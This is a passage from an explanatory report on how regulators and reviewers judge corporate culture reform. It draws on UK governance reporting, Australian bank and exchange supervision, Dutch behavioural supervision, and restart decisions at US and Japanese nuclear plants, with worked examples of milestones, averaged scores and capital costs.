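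The FRC's examples of good reporting show how low the standard is. It praised Haleon, a consumer health company, for reporting that its board had reviewed the culture and produced a road map with "clear milestones and success measures". The passage the FRC reproduced omits both, so an investor could not use it to tell whether Haleon had met them. The medical technology company Smith+Nephew listed "improved employee engagement at 92%" among the outcomes of embedding its culture. The extract gives no earlier figure, and engagement measures climate rather than culture.

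Summarising an earlier FRC review, the law firm Ashurst wrote that about 20 per cent of companies disclosed a clear set of culture metrics and targets, and 28 per cent reported some assurance over culture, mostly from internal auditors or a third party. In August 2025, Board Agenda reported that Lauren Tynen of the FRC wanted companies to describe decisions, their impact and milestones instead of offering "empty words". The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), which covers the next review, says that companies still too often reported what boards had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) adds that companies often confused decisions with their outcomes.

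These reviews assess what companies publish, and a company's programme may well be better than it appears from its annual report, but outsiders can hold a board only to published targets.

### Three milestones in place of one

The plant could replace its June training deadline with three milestones over three years. The control system automatically records every activation of a safety device, so the reviewer has a list of near misses that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report them. Last year the system recorded 120, and workers reported six.

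| Measure | Last year | Month 6: design | Month 18: use | Month 36: persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports made | 24 in the year | 10 test reports | 15 to 40 a month expected | 10 to 40 a month expected |
| Logged events that workers also reported | 6 of 120 (5%) | No target | At least 50% | At least 70% |
| Reports acted on within 60 days | 6 of 24 (25%) | No target | At least 70% | At least 80% |
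| Reports answered within 14 days | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | All 10 test reports | At least 90% | At least 90% |

The figures are invented, and a real plant would have to work out its own from its records.

For the design milestone, the reviewer picks ten real hazards and asks workers on different shifts to report them, without telling managers which reports are tests. If every worker gets a useful answer within 14 days, the system works. This result provides very little evidence about culture, and the plan should include that caveat. Training can be part of this stage, but attendance should not count as a result.

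The use milestone covers months 13 to 18. A report counts as "acted on" only if somebody removed the hazard, or if a manager gave the worker a written reason for leaving it and the reviewer found the reason sound. Under a looser definition, managers will count a note saying "thanks, we are looking into it". The number of reports has an expected range instead of a target. A number outside the range leads to an investigation, but the plant does not fail on that alone.

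By the persistence milestone, the project team has been gone for a year and repairs come out of the ordinary maintenance budget. The period is a full year so that it includes the busiest months, when a report leads to the most lost production. The reviewer also picks out reports that stopped the line and checks what happened afterwards to the overtime of the workers who made them. This check examines the root cause, which the total number of reports would not reveal.

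The plan needs counts as well as percentages, because either alone can mislead a board. Suppose that in the first year workers file 240 reports and managers act on 48. The share acted on has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, although managers have dealt with eight times as many hazards as before. The other 192 reports have gone without action, and the people who wrote them may not write another.

### When more reports are good news

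The control system's log helps a director judge whether a rise in reports from 24 a year to 300 means that the plant has become more dangerous or that workers are reporting more. If the log shows 118 activations, about as many as before, and workers reported 59 of them instead of six, the plant is roughly as hazardous as it was and workers are reporting a much larger share of activations. If activations have risen to 200, the plant may have a new problem with its equipment.

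*Patient safety in the operating room*, a study of a programme to reduce hidden risks in surgery, also attributes a rise in incident reports to a change in reporting behaviour, not to more incidents. Managers who assume the opposite can discourage reporting. Bhattacharya (2019), in *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting*, describes a case in which senior managers announced that frequent near-miss reports were a sign of poor safety. Reports then fell, while the number of near misses probably stayed the same.

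Still, a rise in reports does not prove that a workplace is safer. Bhattacharya also describes a chemical plant where near-miss reports rose by 300 per cent with no evidence that safety had improved. The largest body of evidence comes from English hospitals, where Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared reporting rates with staff surveys and death rates in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* Hospitals tended to report more where staff said that management encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20). They tended to report less where staff said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, since a perfect one is 1 or −1, but they are in the direction one would hope for.

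However, reporting rates were not significantly related to mortality, and Howell and colleagues advised against using them to assess a hospital's safety. That is a good reason not to rank plants by their number of reports. The finding matters less when a plant compares itself with its own baseline, because it came from comparing hospitals, which differ in their patients and reporting habits.

Later in the programme, a fall in reports could also be good news. Say the total drops from 300 to 200 in the third year. If activations have fallen from 120 to 80 and workers still report 70 per cent of them, the repairs are probably working. If activations are still at 120 and workers report only a quarter, people have given up on reporting. The log cannot detect an open gate or a missing lock, and workers might learn to report only what it records, so the reviewer still has to walk round the plant.

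### How an average hides a fall

A board may prefer a single score to several lines of figures, despite the objection that O'Bryan raised to Crown's composites. Suppose the plant averages three components, namely the percentage of staff trained, the percentage of reports answered on time and the percentage of reports acted on. In the first year they stand at 60, 60 and 60:

(60 + 60 + 60) ÷ 3 = 60

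A year later they are 80, 70 and 30:

(80 + 70 + 30) ÷ 3 = 60

The score is unchanged, although managers now act on half the share of reports they did before. Workers are trained and get a prompt reply when they report a faulty valve, but nobody fixes it. If 95 per cent of workers were trained and 95 per cent of reports were answered on time, the score would rise to 73 even though managers still acted on only 30 per cent of reports.

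Giving more weight to repairs would reduce the problem but not remove it. Multiplying the three numbers and taking the cube root, a method that penalises uneven results, only lowers the second year's score to 55. Publishing every component and setting a minimum for each is simpler. With a minimum of 50 per cent, the plant would fail in the second year whatever its average.

### Who sets the targets, and who may change them

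The board should propose the targets, since it is accountable for the objective and must fund it. The production manager can advise on what is feasible but should not have the final say, because a missed target counts against him. Workers should be consulted on matters such as how soon they expect a reply. The reviewer then checks that each measure could show failure, and the regulator approves the set before any results come in. If the regulator wrote the targets itself, the board could blame it for a bad plan, and the regulator would later be assessing its own work.

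Some revisions to a milestone are necessary. If new sensors raise the number of logged events from 120 to 240 a year and workers still report 60, the share they report falls from 50 to 25 per cent even though their behaviour hasn't changed. Closing a unit or finding an error in the baseline would also justify a revision, but the prospect of missing the target would not. Where possible, the board should decide on a revision before it sees the figures for the period affected.

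Suppose that in month 17 managers expect to have acted on 52 per cent of reports, against a target of 70 per cent, and the board cuts the target to 50. A month later the plant reports that it has met its milestone, and anyone who sees only the current plan will think it succeeded. If the board has to publish both targets, the result against each and the reason for the change, readers can see that the plant missed its original target by 18 points. Crown has to explain changes to its plan to the regulator, but publication also lets the plant's workers check the stated reason, and they are often best placed to know whether it is true.

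### Pay and Goodhart's law

The plant's production manager earns a bonus for output, so each report that stops the line costs him money. If the board leaves that bonus unchanged, it is asking him to pay for its culture programme out of his own earnings. This is the best argument for tying some pay to safety. The main argument against it is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

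Bhattacharya studied a shipping company that required each of its more than 50 vessels to report at least 30 hazards and two or three near misses a month. In 2017 the company raised the hazard quota to 40 and offered a financial reward to the ship that reported the most. Between 2015 and 2017 the average number of hazards reported per ship rose from 222 a year to 971. Near-miss reports hardly changed, averaging 28, 30 and 31.8 per ship over the three years. Those averages all fall within the near-miss quota, which works out at 24 to 36 a year, so they may reflect the quota more than how often something nearly went wrong.

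Bhattacharya concluded that the extra reporting did not lead to fewer near misses or incidents. Yet incidents per ship fell from 5.6 in 2015 to 5.2 in 2016 and 3.6 in 2017, and the company believed that reporting had helped. With one company and no comparison group, the totals cannot show whether it did. Bhattacharya also counted reports without judging their content. Other research reviewed in the study found that mandatory systems had collected reports of coffee spills, rotten fruit and a lack of beef for dinner on Wednesdays, alongside reports of blocked emergency exits.

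Evidence on rewards is also mixed. Bhattacharya cites studies in which financial and other rewards improved employees' safety performance, and one in which the effect was greatest in the first six months and then faded. In a survey of organisations that used safety incentives, half said the incentives caused people not to report injuries. Most of this research concerns front-line workers. Executives have more power to fix hazards and more control over what the company records, so the results may not apply to them.

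The plant should be careful about what it pays bonuses for. A bonus for few injuries rewards people for not reporting them, and a bonus for many reports encourages trivial ones. Paying the production manager according to the share of reports acted on is safer, because he controls the repairs and the reviewer can inspect them. He could still favour the cheaper repairs, so the board should leave the comparison with the control system's log out of his bonus to keep at least one measure free of that pressure. Deliberate gaming is a further problem that calls for an auditor.

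Few companies have gone even this far. Grant Thornton's *2025 Corporate Governance Review* (2025) reports that 13 per cent of companies include culture in annual bonuses and 6 per cent in long-term incentive plans. Boards can also cancel awards that executives have not yet received (malus) or recover money already paid (clawback). Macfarlanes reports that all but one of the companies in the FRC's 2026 sample had such provisions, but only one company reported using them. These provisions cover many kinds of failure besides safety, and some boards may have had no reason to act. But an executive who looked at that record would not expect to lose much. The plant's board could make a missed milestone automatically cancel part of the bonus unless the directors publish their reasons for paying it.

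## How do bank supervisors use capital and independent reviewers to test culture programmes?

A bank supervisor can make a slow culture programme expensive for the whole bank, not just for a few executives who lose bonuses, by raising the minimum capital the bank must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's bank supervisor, used this power against Commonwealth Bank of Australia in 2018, along with a reform plan and an independent reviewer.

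### A complacent bank

Over several years, Commonwealth Bank charged customers for financial advice it never gave them, used an outdated medical definition to refuse heart attack claims, breached anti-money-laundering rules and sold credit card insurance to people who could not claim on it. APRA appointed a panel of three to find out why and published the panel's report on 1 May 2018 (APRA, 2018). The panel's best-known conclusion was that "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution", a line APRA was still quoting four years later (APRA, 2022).

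The panel blamed the bank's complacency, its habit of reacting to risks instead of anticipating them, its failure to learn from mistakes, and a collegiality that kept managers from challenging one another. A staff survey could easily have recorded that collegiality as a strength.

The panel made 35 recommendations, and the bank signed an enforceable undertaking, a legally binding promise to APRA. Commonwealth Bank (2018) told investors that it had 60 days to agree a plan with a measurable response to each recommendation, a timeline and named executives. It also had to appoint an APRA-approved reviewer, who would report to APRA every three months. APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement, and the bank agreed not to ask for the extra amount to be removed until it could show that it had kept its promises.

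The reviewer was Promontory, a consultancy owned by IBM. Its first report, *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s Remedial Action Plan* (2018), describes a plan of 153 milestones, which later grew to 177. As at Crown, most of the work went through stages called design, implement and embed. Each recommendation also had a "target state" describing how the bank would operate once it had dealt with the problem.

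### How a milestone passed

The process for each milestone went roughly as follows:

1. The manager in charge finished the work, and the bank's programme team assembled a closure pack of evidence, much like Crown's. Packs ranged from a dozen pages to more than a thousand.
2. The bank's risk staff reported on whether the work met the closure criteria. Early in the programme an outside firm also checked the quality of each pack. The manager and the accountable executive then signed it.
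3. Promontory read the pack, interviewed staff where necessary, watched demonstrations of new systems and wrote an initial assessment.
4. Promontory either closed the milestone as "complete and effective" or sent the bank questions and requests for more documents, interviews or work.
5. The bank replied and Promontory revised its assessment, if necessary more than once. They were to take any disagreement to APRA.
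6. Promontory sometimes closed a milestone but recorded further work that the bank had promised, and checked for it at the next stage.

For work still under way, Promontory relied on the bank's own progress reports.

The closure criteria for a design milestone often required only that something exist, such as a training programme or a board-approved paper, so Promontory also tested whether the work gave the bank a sound basis for reaching the target state. Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s Remedial Action Plan* (2021), the last report in the series, states that the reviewers challenged most design milestones before accepting them. The review therefore went beyond checking paperwork, although a challenge could be as minor as a request for a missing document.

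For an embed milestone, the bank had to show that it had reached the target state and had a "sustainability plan" for staying there. Promontory thought the early sustainability plans focused too much on process and too little on outcomes. It also tested samples of the bank's work and found poor data in RiskInSite, one of the bank's risk systems. This testing mostly covered systems and data, which are easier to sample than behaviour, such as whether a junior manager is willing to contradict a senior one. To assess behaviour, Promontory relied more on interviews and on sitting in on meetings, including some board meetings.

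The bank and Promontory set the test late. They worked out what "embed" meant, and what would prove it, only as those milestones approached.

The last and most demanding step was closing a whole recommendation, for which the bank had to show that it had maintained the target state since closing the embed milestone. In some cases too little time had passed to tell, and in others the evidence depended on an annual pay round or audit that had not yet taken place. Promontory closed some recommendations anyway and left the bank to supply the missing evidence during a "transition period" after the plan ended.

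During the pandemic in 2020, the bank also changed the plan by moving some of its new group-wide risk standards out of the programme, to be introduced later as ordinary business. Promontory agreed to the changes but described the postponed work as "material". Commonwealth Bank's (2021) announcement that every milestone was complete and effective therefore referred to a narrower plan than the one APRA had approved in 2018. Promontory acknowledged that the results were uneven and wrote that some outcomes had "just passed".

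### What the extra capital cost

APRA released the capital in two steps. The milestone counts below come from Promontory's final report.

| Date | Extra capital | State of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | A$1 billion | The bank had signed the undertaking |
| November 2020 | A$500 million | By the end of September the bank had submitted 157 of 177 milestones and 21 of 45 recommendations |
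| September 2021 | A$500 million | Promontory had closed every milestone and recommendation |
| September 2022 | None | The transition period was over and APRA had finished its own checks |

(The plan split some of the 35 recommendations into parts, which is why there are 45.)

The bank kept this capital but could not return it to shareholders or use it to support new loans. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so funding a bank with more capital and less debt costs more. If shareholders wanted 10 per cent and lenders 5 per cent, for example, an extra A$1 billion of capital would cost about A$50 million a year before tax.

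The add-on also lowered the ratio that investors use to judge a bank's strength, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other exposures, adjusted for how risky they are). *CBA sheds last $6.2bn of Apra’s op RWA add-on*, an article on Risk.net, equates the last A$500 million of the add-on with about A$6.2 billion of these assets. Take a bank with A$50 billion of capital and A$450 billion of risk-weighted assets:

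50 ÷ 450 = 11.11 per cent

If the supervisor removes an add-on worth A$6.2 billion of assets, the ratio becomes:

50 ÷ 443.8 = 11.27 per cent

The gain is about 16 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Commonwealth Bank (2020) reported an actual gain of 17 basis points from the first release, and Commonwealth Bank (2022) reported 15 from the second. A large bank can bear a cost of this size, so the publicity probably mattered as well.

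The add-on's main advantage is that APRA could adjust it. APRA could halve the penalty when the bank was partly reformed and keep the other half until it had seen further reform, whereas Victoria's casino regulator had to choose between keeping Crown and removing it. Delay is expensive for the bank because the cost continues until the problem is fixed. The add-on also makes sense as protection, since a bank with poor controls is more likely to lose money.

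A capital add-on gives managers a reason to press for the plan to be closed early. APRA dealt with this by keeping A$500 million in place for a year after the plan was complete. Shareholders also bear the cost of an add-on, whether or not they had anything to do with the misconduct. The bank addressed this by making executives' pay depend partly on delivering the plan.

APRA also imposed capital add-ons on other banks. After the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, it asked 36 banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess their own risk governance. FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB’s operational risk capital add-on* reports that APRA imposed an A$500 million add-on on National Australia Bank in July 2019 and removed it once satisfied with the bank's reforms. Martin's *APRA lifts $500m capital add-on as Westpac completes risk overhaul* reports that APRA removed the last A$500 million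 of Westpac's add-on after that bank also completed a programme. APRA instead increased the add-on for ANZ, the other member of Australia's big four.

### ANZ and the stock exchange

APRA had required ANZ to hold an extra A$500 million of capital since 2019. It raised the amount to A$750 million in 2024 and announced an increase to A$1 billion on 3 April 2025 (APRA, 2025). The 2024 increase came amid suspected misconduct at ANZ's bond trading unit, which had overstated the value of the government bonds it traded by more than A$50 billion. By then, ANZ had held extra capital for about five years without fixing its risk culture to APRA's satisfaction, so the sanction is not enough by itself.

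In 2025 APRA also obtained a court-enforceable undertaking from ANZ. ANZ had to identify the root causes of its failures, produce a plan to address them and appoint an independent reviewer. FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ for weaknesses in risk management* reports that an accountable executive or the chair of a board committee must attest in writing when the work is done and the target states are "substantially achieved". ANZ must also include delivery of the plan in executives' pay scorecards.

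ANZ (2025) reported that APRA approved the plan on 7 November. ANZ also chose Promontory as its reviewer. In December APRA rewrote the clause on the reviewer's duties. Under APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking Varied* (2025), APRA must approve the scope of the reviewer's work in writing, and the reviewer must report on ANZ's progress in carrying out the activities and achieving the target states. This makes it harder for ANZ to claim that the bank has changed just because it has finished the activities. By July 2026 ANZ had a public page for Promontory's progress reports. The A$1 billion capital add-on stays in place until ANZ has completed the work to APRA's satisfaction.

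The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial markets, has since imposed a similar charge on ASX, a non-bank company that runs the country's main stock exchange and the systems that settle its trades. ASX had a full-day outage in November 2020 and a settlement failure in December 2024. ASIC (2026) says it commissioned an inquiry in June 2025 because years of expert reviews, enforcement and licence conditions had not produced the result it wanted.

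The inquiry panel held 140 interviews, read more than 10,000 documents and ran focus groups on culture. It found that ASX had become "insular and defensive" and had underinvested in its systems while favouring returns to shareholders. After the interim report in December 2025, ASIC required ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital. According to ASIC's industry newsletter *MIU* (2026), ASX must have this capital in place by 30 June 2027 and hold it until it has finished the agreed work.

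The charge directly addressed one of the causes, that ASX had put its shareholders first, because they now received less. ASX cut its dividends from 85 to 75 per cent of profit, partly because of the charge, according to The Nightly's *ASIC report slams ASX culture, leadership, governance*. Its shares also fell by nearly 6 per cent on the day of the announcement, though investors were reacting to the panel's criticisms as well.

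ASIC made ASX reset its existing transformation programme, Accelerate, with clear milestones. The panel delivered its final report on 31 March 2026, and ASX had until 30 June to agree the reset with ASIC and the Reserve Bank of Australia. ASX's experience is a reason not to treat the existence of a plan as progress.

### Watching the board directly

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), relies less on plans. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* describes how the bank concluded from the 2008 financial crisis that supervising "figures and facts" was not enough, and in 2010 began to supervise behaviour and culture as well. Its supervisors, some of whom are psychologists, interview directors and staff and sit in on board meetings. They watch who speaks, who defers to whom and whether anybody questions the chief executive, then discuss the patterns with the board.

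This method suits a problem like Commonwealth Bank's. The FRC's *De Nederlandsche Bank* describes DNB's concern about boards that tend towards "consensus and optimism" and give the impression that dissent is unwelcome. The minutes in a closure pack could show that such a board had discussed every risk, but an observer in the room might notice that nobody had disagreed.

DNB had completed about 50 examinations in the financial sector by 2015. DNB (2023) drew on later examinations at 19 banks. DNB says it wants to press for changes before risks arise, but it began most of these later examinations because of a specific concern.

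Directors who know that a supervisor is watching may behave better than usual, and a few meetings are a small sample. The FRC's article also notes that DNB spends less time on how culture develops at lower levels. At Crown the most persistent problems were among middle managers, whom an observer in the boardroom would not see. DNB's approach is better for diagnosing a problem than for deciding when to end a sanction, since a supervisor who wants to release capital in stages must agree in advance what each stage requires. The two approaches overlap, because Promontory also attended board meetings.

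### Who pays the reviewer?

DNB's examiners work for the supervisor, whereas Commonwealth Bank appointed Promontory and was its client. Promontory's role is therefore open to the objection that a reviewer who depends on banks for work will hesitate to fail one.

Promontory had worked for this bank before. ifa's *CBA to review 4,610 client files* (2014) reports that the bank appointed it that August to oversee a review of past financial advice. Promontory commented on the draft plan in 2018 and helped to decide what evidence the embed stage needed, which gave it some stake in the plan's success. The bank hired it again in 2024 and 2025 to examine whether the reforms had lasted, so Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) partly assessed reforms that Promontory had already certified.

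None of this proves that Promontory was lenient at Commonwealth Bank, but the concern has some basis. New York's financial regulator concluded in 2015 that Promontory had shown a lack of independent judgement in reports on another bank, Standard Chartered.

Australia's arrangements include several safeguards. APRA approved Promontory's appointment and received its reports directly. The bank could see drafts only to identify factual errors, and Promontory had the final say. Reviewers also have a commercial reason to be strict, since those with a reputation for leniency risk losing APRA's approval for later work. The bank published all 13 quarterly reports, so outsiders could read the criticisms, but they saw only summaries of the evidence, not the closure packs.

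The strongest safeguard was that Promontory could not release the capital. APRA did its own validation before removing each half, and it kept the second A$500 million in place even after Promontory had closed every item. Still, APRA's judgement drew partly on Promontory's. Kavanagh's *APRA cuts CBA's capital add-on* shows APRA explaining the 2020 decision by citing Promontory's latest report, which had found significant progress but a substantial body of work still to do.

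A supervisor could go further by choosing the reviewer itself, sending the bank the bill and barring the reviewer from other work for that bank for some years. This would narrow the choice of firms, since few consultancies know large banks well without having worked for them. The reviewer would also still hope for business from other banks. The supervisor would still need enough staff of its own to repeat some of the reviewer's tests and compare the results.

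## How have nuclear and aviation regulators decided that a culture was good enough to resume work?

Nuclear and aviation regulators can keep a reactor shut, or limit how many aircraft a factory builds, until they judge the company fit to resume. This is harsher than making a bank hold extra capital, because the bank can go on lending. Regulators have used these powers at the Millstone and Davis-Besse nuclear plants in the United States, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan, and at Boeing. In each case they had to decide how much evidence of reform was enough, and most of that evidence came from a period when the company was not working normally.

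### Millstone

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors at Millstone, in Waterford, Connecticut. Its licence for Unit 1 required workers to wait 150 hours after shutdown before moving used fuel out of the reactor, so that the fuel could cool. According to *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), a critical account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, workers frequently started sooner and routinely removed the whole core, although the plant's safety studies assumed they would remove only part of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated in late 1995. Early in 1996 Northeast shut the other two reactors over faults in their safety systems, and in June the NRC decided that no Millstone reactor could restart without a vote of its commissioners.

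The NRC dealt with engineering and culture separately. In August it ordered Northeast to hire an outside firm to check the plant's design. In October the NRC issued a second order, *EA-96-439* (1996), about the treatment of employees who raised safety concerns. Northeast's own studies since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers failed to fix known problems and tended to punish people who reported them, so another diagnosis was unlikely to help. Employees had also taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which interpreted this as a sign that the company's own channels did not work.

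The NRC gave Northeast 60 days to produce a plan that addressed the root causes, and 30 days to propose an outside overseer. It required that nobody on the overseer's team had been directly involved in the activities they would check. The overseer had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time. Oversight would continue until Northeast showed "by its performance" that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

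Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants. NRC staff interviewed each team member by telephone and asked both firms to swear that they were financially independent of each other. Little Harbor's contract also barred it from working at any site of Northeast's parent company for 12 months after the order ended. The bar was meant to remove the incentive to write favorable reports in the hope of more work, which is the usual objection to reviewers like Promontory.

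Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, set out the NRC staff's case for letting the first reactor restart. The staff were judging what the NRC calls a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. This is narrower than safety culture as a whole, and easier to test. Northeast had to show that:

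- employees were willing to raise concerns;
- managers evaluated, prioritised and resolved those concerns effectively;
- the employee concerns programme, a confidential channel outside the normal chain of command, dealt with whatever managers had not resolved; and
- line managers found and fixed the parts of the site where people did not feel free to speak.

Northeast wrote these four criteria itself, and none of them contains a number. Little Harbor listed 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, matched them to the criteria, and graded everything on a five-step scale: red, yellow minus, yellow, yellow plus and green. A restart required at least yellow. The grades depended on judgement, but the scale included failing grades, which most of the measures on Crown's scorecard did not have.

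Much of the evidence came from interviews. Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every work group and department. The first round was supposed to be the baseline, but Northeast had begun to carry out its plan in February 1997, so the baseline reflected a site that was already reforming. In August 1997 Little Harbor told the commissioners that 100 per cent of the workers it had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected, according to the NRC's (1997) reply to him, that this implied the workers felt free to raise concerns with the company. A worker who trusted only the government would also have counted as willing.

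The figures on complaints are more informative. The NRC received 71 allegations about Millstone in 1996 and 74 in 1997, the most for any American nuclear site that year. Over the same period, the concerns that people took to Northeast rose from 96 to 199. The company therefore received about 1.4 concerns for every allegation to the NRC in 1996, and 2.7 in 1997. This ratio is more useful than either count alone because it reflects where people expected a fair hearing. It is still rough, since some people may have complained to both, and the concerns included matters such as sexual harassment as well as nuclear safety.

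Northeast's count of "focus areas", the parts of the site where people had trouble raising concerns, also looked better than it was. It fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998, but the company had stopped adding an area if it caught the problem early and began to deal with it. NRC staff accepted the new policy and noted that the count might no longer be a useful indicator.

The best test came from two disputes in the summer of 1997, well after the reforms had begun. Northeast disciplined present and former training staff, which led to allegations of discrimination. It also took action against two contractors who worked on valves, then decided it had been wrong and reversed the action. In response, it set up an Executive Review Board to examine every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before managers carried it out. The board asked whether the action might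 be retaliation and whether it would make other workers afraid to speak up. This reform was well aimed because, on Schein's account, people should learn more from a safeguard on dismissals than from a course on speaking up.

NRC staff credited Northeast with admitting its mistakes and responding faster when a third dispute arose. They recommended a restart in April 1998, although much of the work was unfinished and 40 of Little Harbor's 111 recommendations still needed further evaluation of the company's response. Little Harbor remarked on the "extraordinary level of resources" then supporting the work environment. The concerns programme had grown from three or four full-time people to about 25, some 15 of them contractors, and nobody could yet know what would happen when those people left.

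The staff also examined the backlog of unfinished maintenance and engineering work, one of the outcomes that INSAG-4 recommends watching. They found errors in Northeast's list of jobs that could wait until after the restart, but judged the combined safety risk to be low. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the restart depended on further work, including better operator performance while the plant heated up. The commissioners authorised the restart on 15 June 1998, and Unit 3 was running again in July.

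Seven months after that decision, Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended that the commissioners end Little Harbor's oversight. NRC staff had visited about every three weeks and carried out two week-long evaluations. Allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four or five months, and Little Harbor had been doing much less work. This is stronger evidence than any available before the restart, because Northeast had kept up its performance while running a reactor with less help.

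But the staff also reported "some fragility" in the programmes. Northeast was reorganising its management, and the NRC had not finished its enforcement case over the valve contractors. The staff expected to issue the enforcement decision only after the commissioners had considered whether to end oversight, which seems like the wrong order. One commissioner voted to approve the recommendation while acknowledging issues that the agency's inspector general had recently raised (NRC, 1999).

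Northeast then wanted to keep Little Harbor for periodic assessments, which meant lifting the 12-month bar on further work. The NRC staff did not object. This was a sensible choice for Millstone, because Little Harbor had been critical and had won the trust of local people. But it weakens the safeguard elsewhere, because a reviewer who knows that the regulator may lift such a bar has some reason to hope for more work.

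NEAC, Connecticut's advisory council on nuclear energy, recorded that the commissioners approved the restart of Unit 2 in April 1999. Dominion Energy later took over the station. The company's chief nuclear officer told The Day (2021), a local newspaper, that employees did not fear coming forward, but an assurance from the owner is not much evidence either way.

### Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse, near Toledo in Ohio, the NRC kept outside assessors involved for much longer. In March 2002 it sent inspectors to investigate a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Reactor coolant had leaked undetected for long enough to corrode the metal. Within a day of the inspectors' arrival, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, agreed not to restart without the NRC's approval (Federal Register, 2004). The NRC later rated FirstEnergy's failure "Red", meaning it had high safety significance.

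The regulator and the industry had spent almost a decade trying to understand and prevent the cracking behind the corrosion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Because the danger was already known, the company had to explain why nobody had acted on the signs, and its culture became part of the case for restart.

A special NRC panel oversaw Davis-Besse's recovery using a restart checklist. In *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, the panel's chairman, Grobe, reported that NRC staff had finished the work needed to resolve every issue on the list. The panel recommended a restart but wanted a legally binding order to take effect at the same time. In slides for a February meeting, the NRC (2004) said the order was meant to "Ensure Performance Improvements are Lasting". The panel was in effect admitting that a completed checklist could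 not show whether the improvements would last.

On 8 March 2004 the NRC approved the restart and issued order *EA-03-214*. Under the order, FirstEnergy had to commission outside assessments of operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture every year for five years. According to a later NRC letter, the company had to name the assessors and describe the scope of their work 90 days in advance. This gave the NRC time to object to a weak assessor or a narrow plan, though FirstEnergy chose both.

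Over five years, assessors completed 20 assessments across four areas. The NRC reviewed them all, verified the assessors' credentials, did its own inspections and concluded in September 2009 that FirstEnergy had met the order's conditions. The company also paid US$28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department.

This arrangement has an advantage over the one at Millstone because yearly assessments can detect a decline after the initial reforms, and they continue after the regulator has given up its main source of pressure by allowing the restart. Their weakness is that FirstEnergy could comply by having an assessment done, even if the results were poor. The value of the order therefore depended on what the NRC did with the reports and on the agency's own inspections.

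The order did not prevent every problem with speaking up. Under NRC's *EA-04-224*, FirstEnergy settled an employee-protection case in 2005 by agreeing to train contractors at Davis-Besse and its other plants to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. In return, the NRC did not issue a notice of violation. The training was easy to verify, but it would have helped only if the contractors' problem was a lack of knowledge.

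The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* compares a survey of Davis-Besse's workforce with one of the NRC's own staff. At Davis-Besse, 70 per cent felt free to raise concerns with management, and 67 per cent believed that management wanted to hear them. At the NRC, 69 per cent were willing to use its formal channels for dissent, and 61 per cent believed that management wanted to hear the truth. The questions differed, so the results are only roughly comparable. But the comparison suggests that there is no obvious pass mark for how many employees must feel free to speak, since the NRC would find it awkward to insist on 90 per cent from a power company when its own staff gave answers like these.

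### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Japan's Niigata Prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami. TEPCO was preparing to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa when the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's regulator, found that the plant could not reliably keep intruders out. Detection equipment and its backups were defective in several places, and someone had used an ID card without authorisation.

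These were security failures rather than reactor safety failures, but they involved the same habits, such as whether staff repair a defective safeguard or get used to it. In March 2021 the NRA gave the lapses a preliminary rating of "red", the worst of four levels. World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities* reports that the regulator prohibited TEPCO in April from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. This effectively barred TEPCO from running the reactors, because it could not load fuel.

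The NRA inspected in phases, and one phase checked whether TEPCO's corrective actions were working in practice. In September 2022, more than a year into the ban, the NRA approved three policies on what the inspections had to confirm. The first, according to the NRA, was strong protection of nuclear material. As at Commonwealth Bank, the regulator decided important parts of the test after the programme had begun.

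TEPCO also set up an office, directly supervised by the company's president, to watch how people at its plants behaved around security. Observing behaviour is more direct than counting training sessions, though people behave carefully when they know this office is watching. In December 2023 the NRA's chairman and another commissioner visited the site and then questioned the president, according to the industry association JAIF. Kyodo News reports that the additional inspections took 4,268 hours. That is a little over two years of full-time work for one inspector, spread over 32 months.

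On 27 December 2023 the NRA lifted the ban. It also reconsidered whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant, and found no reason to change its earlier conclusion that the company was "eligible". Like those who judged Crown's suitability, the NRA had to assess a company with a terrible history and a recent record of improvement. In its statement *Operational Ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Lifted* (2023), CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, asked whether the NRA was qualified to make the decision.

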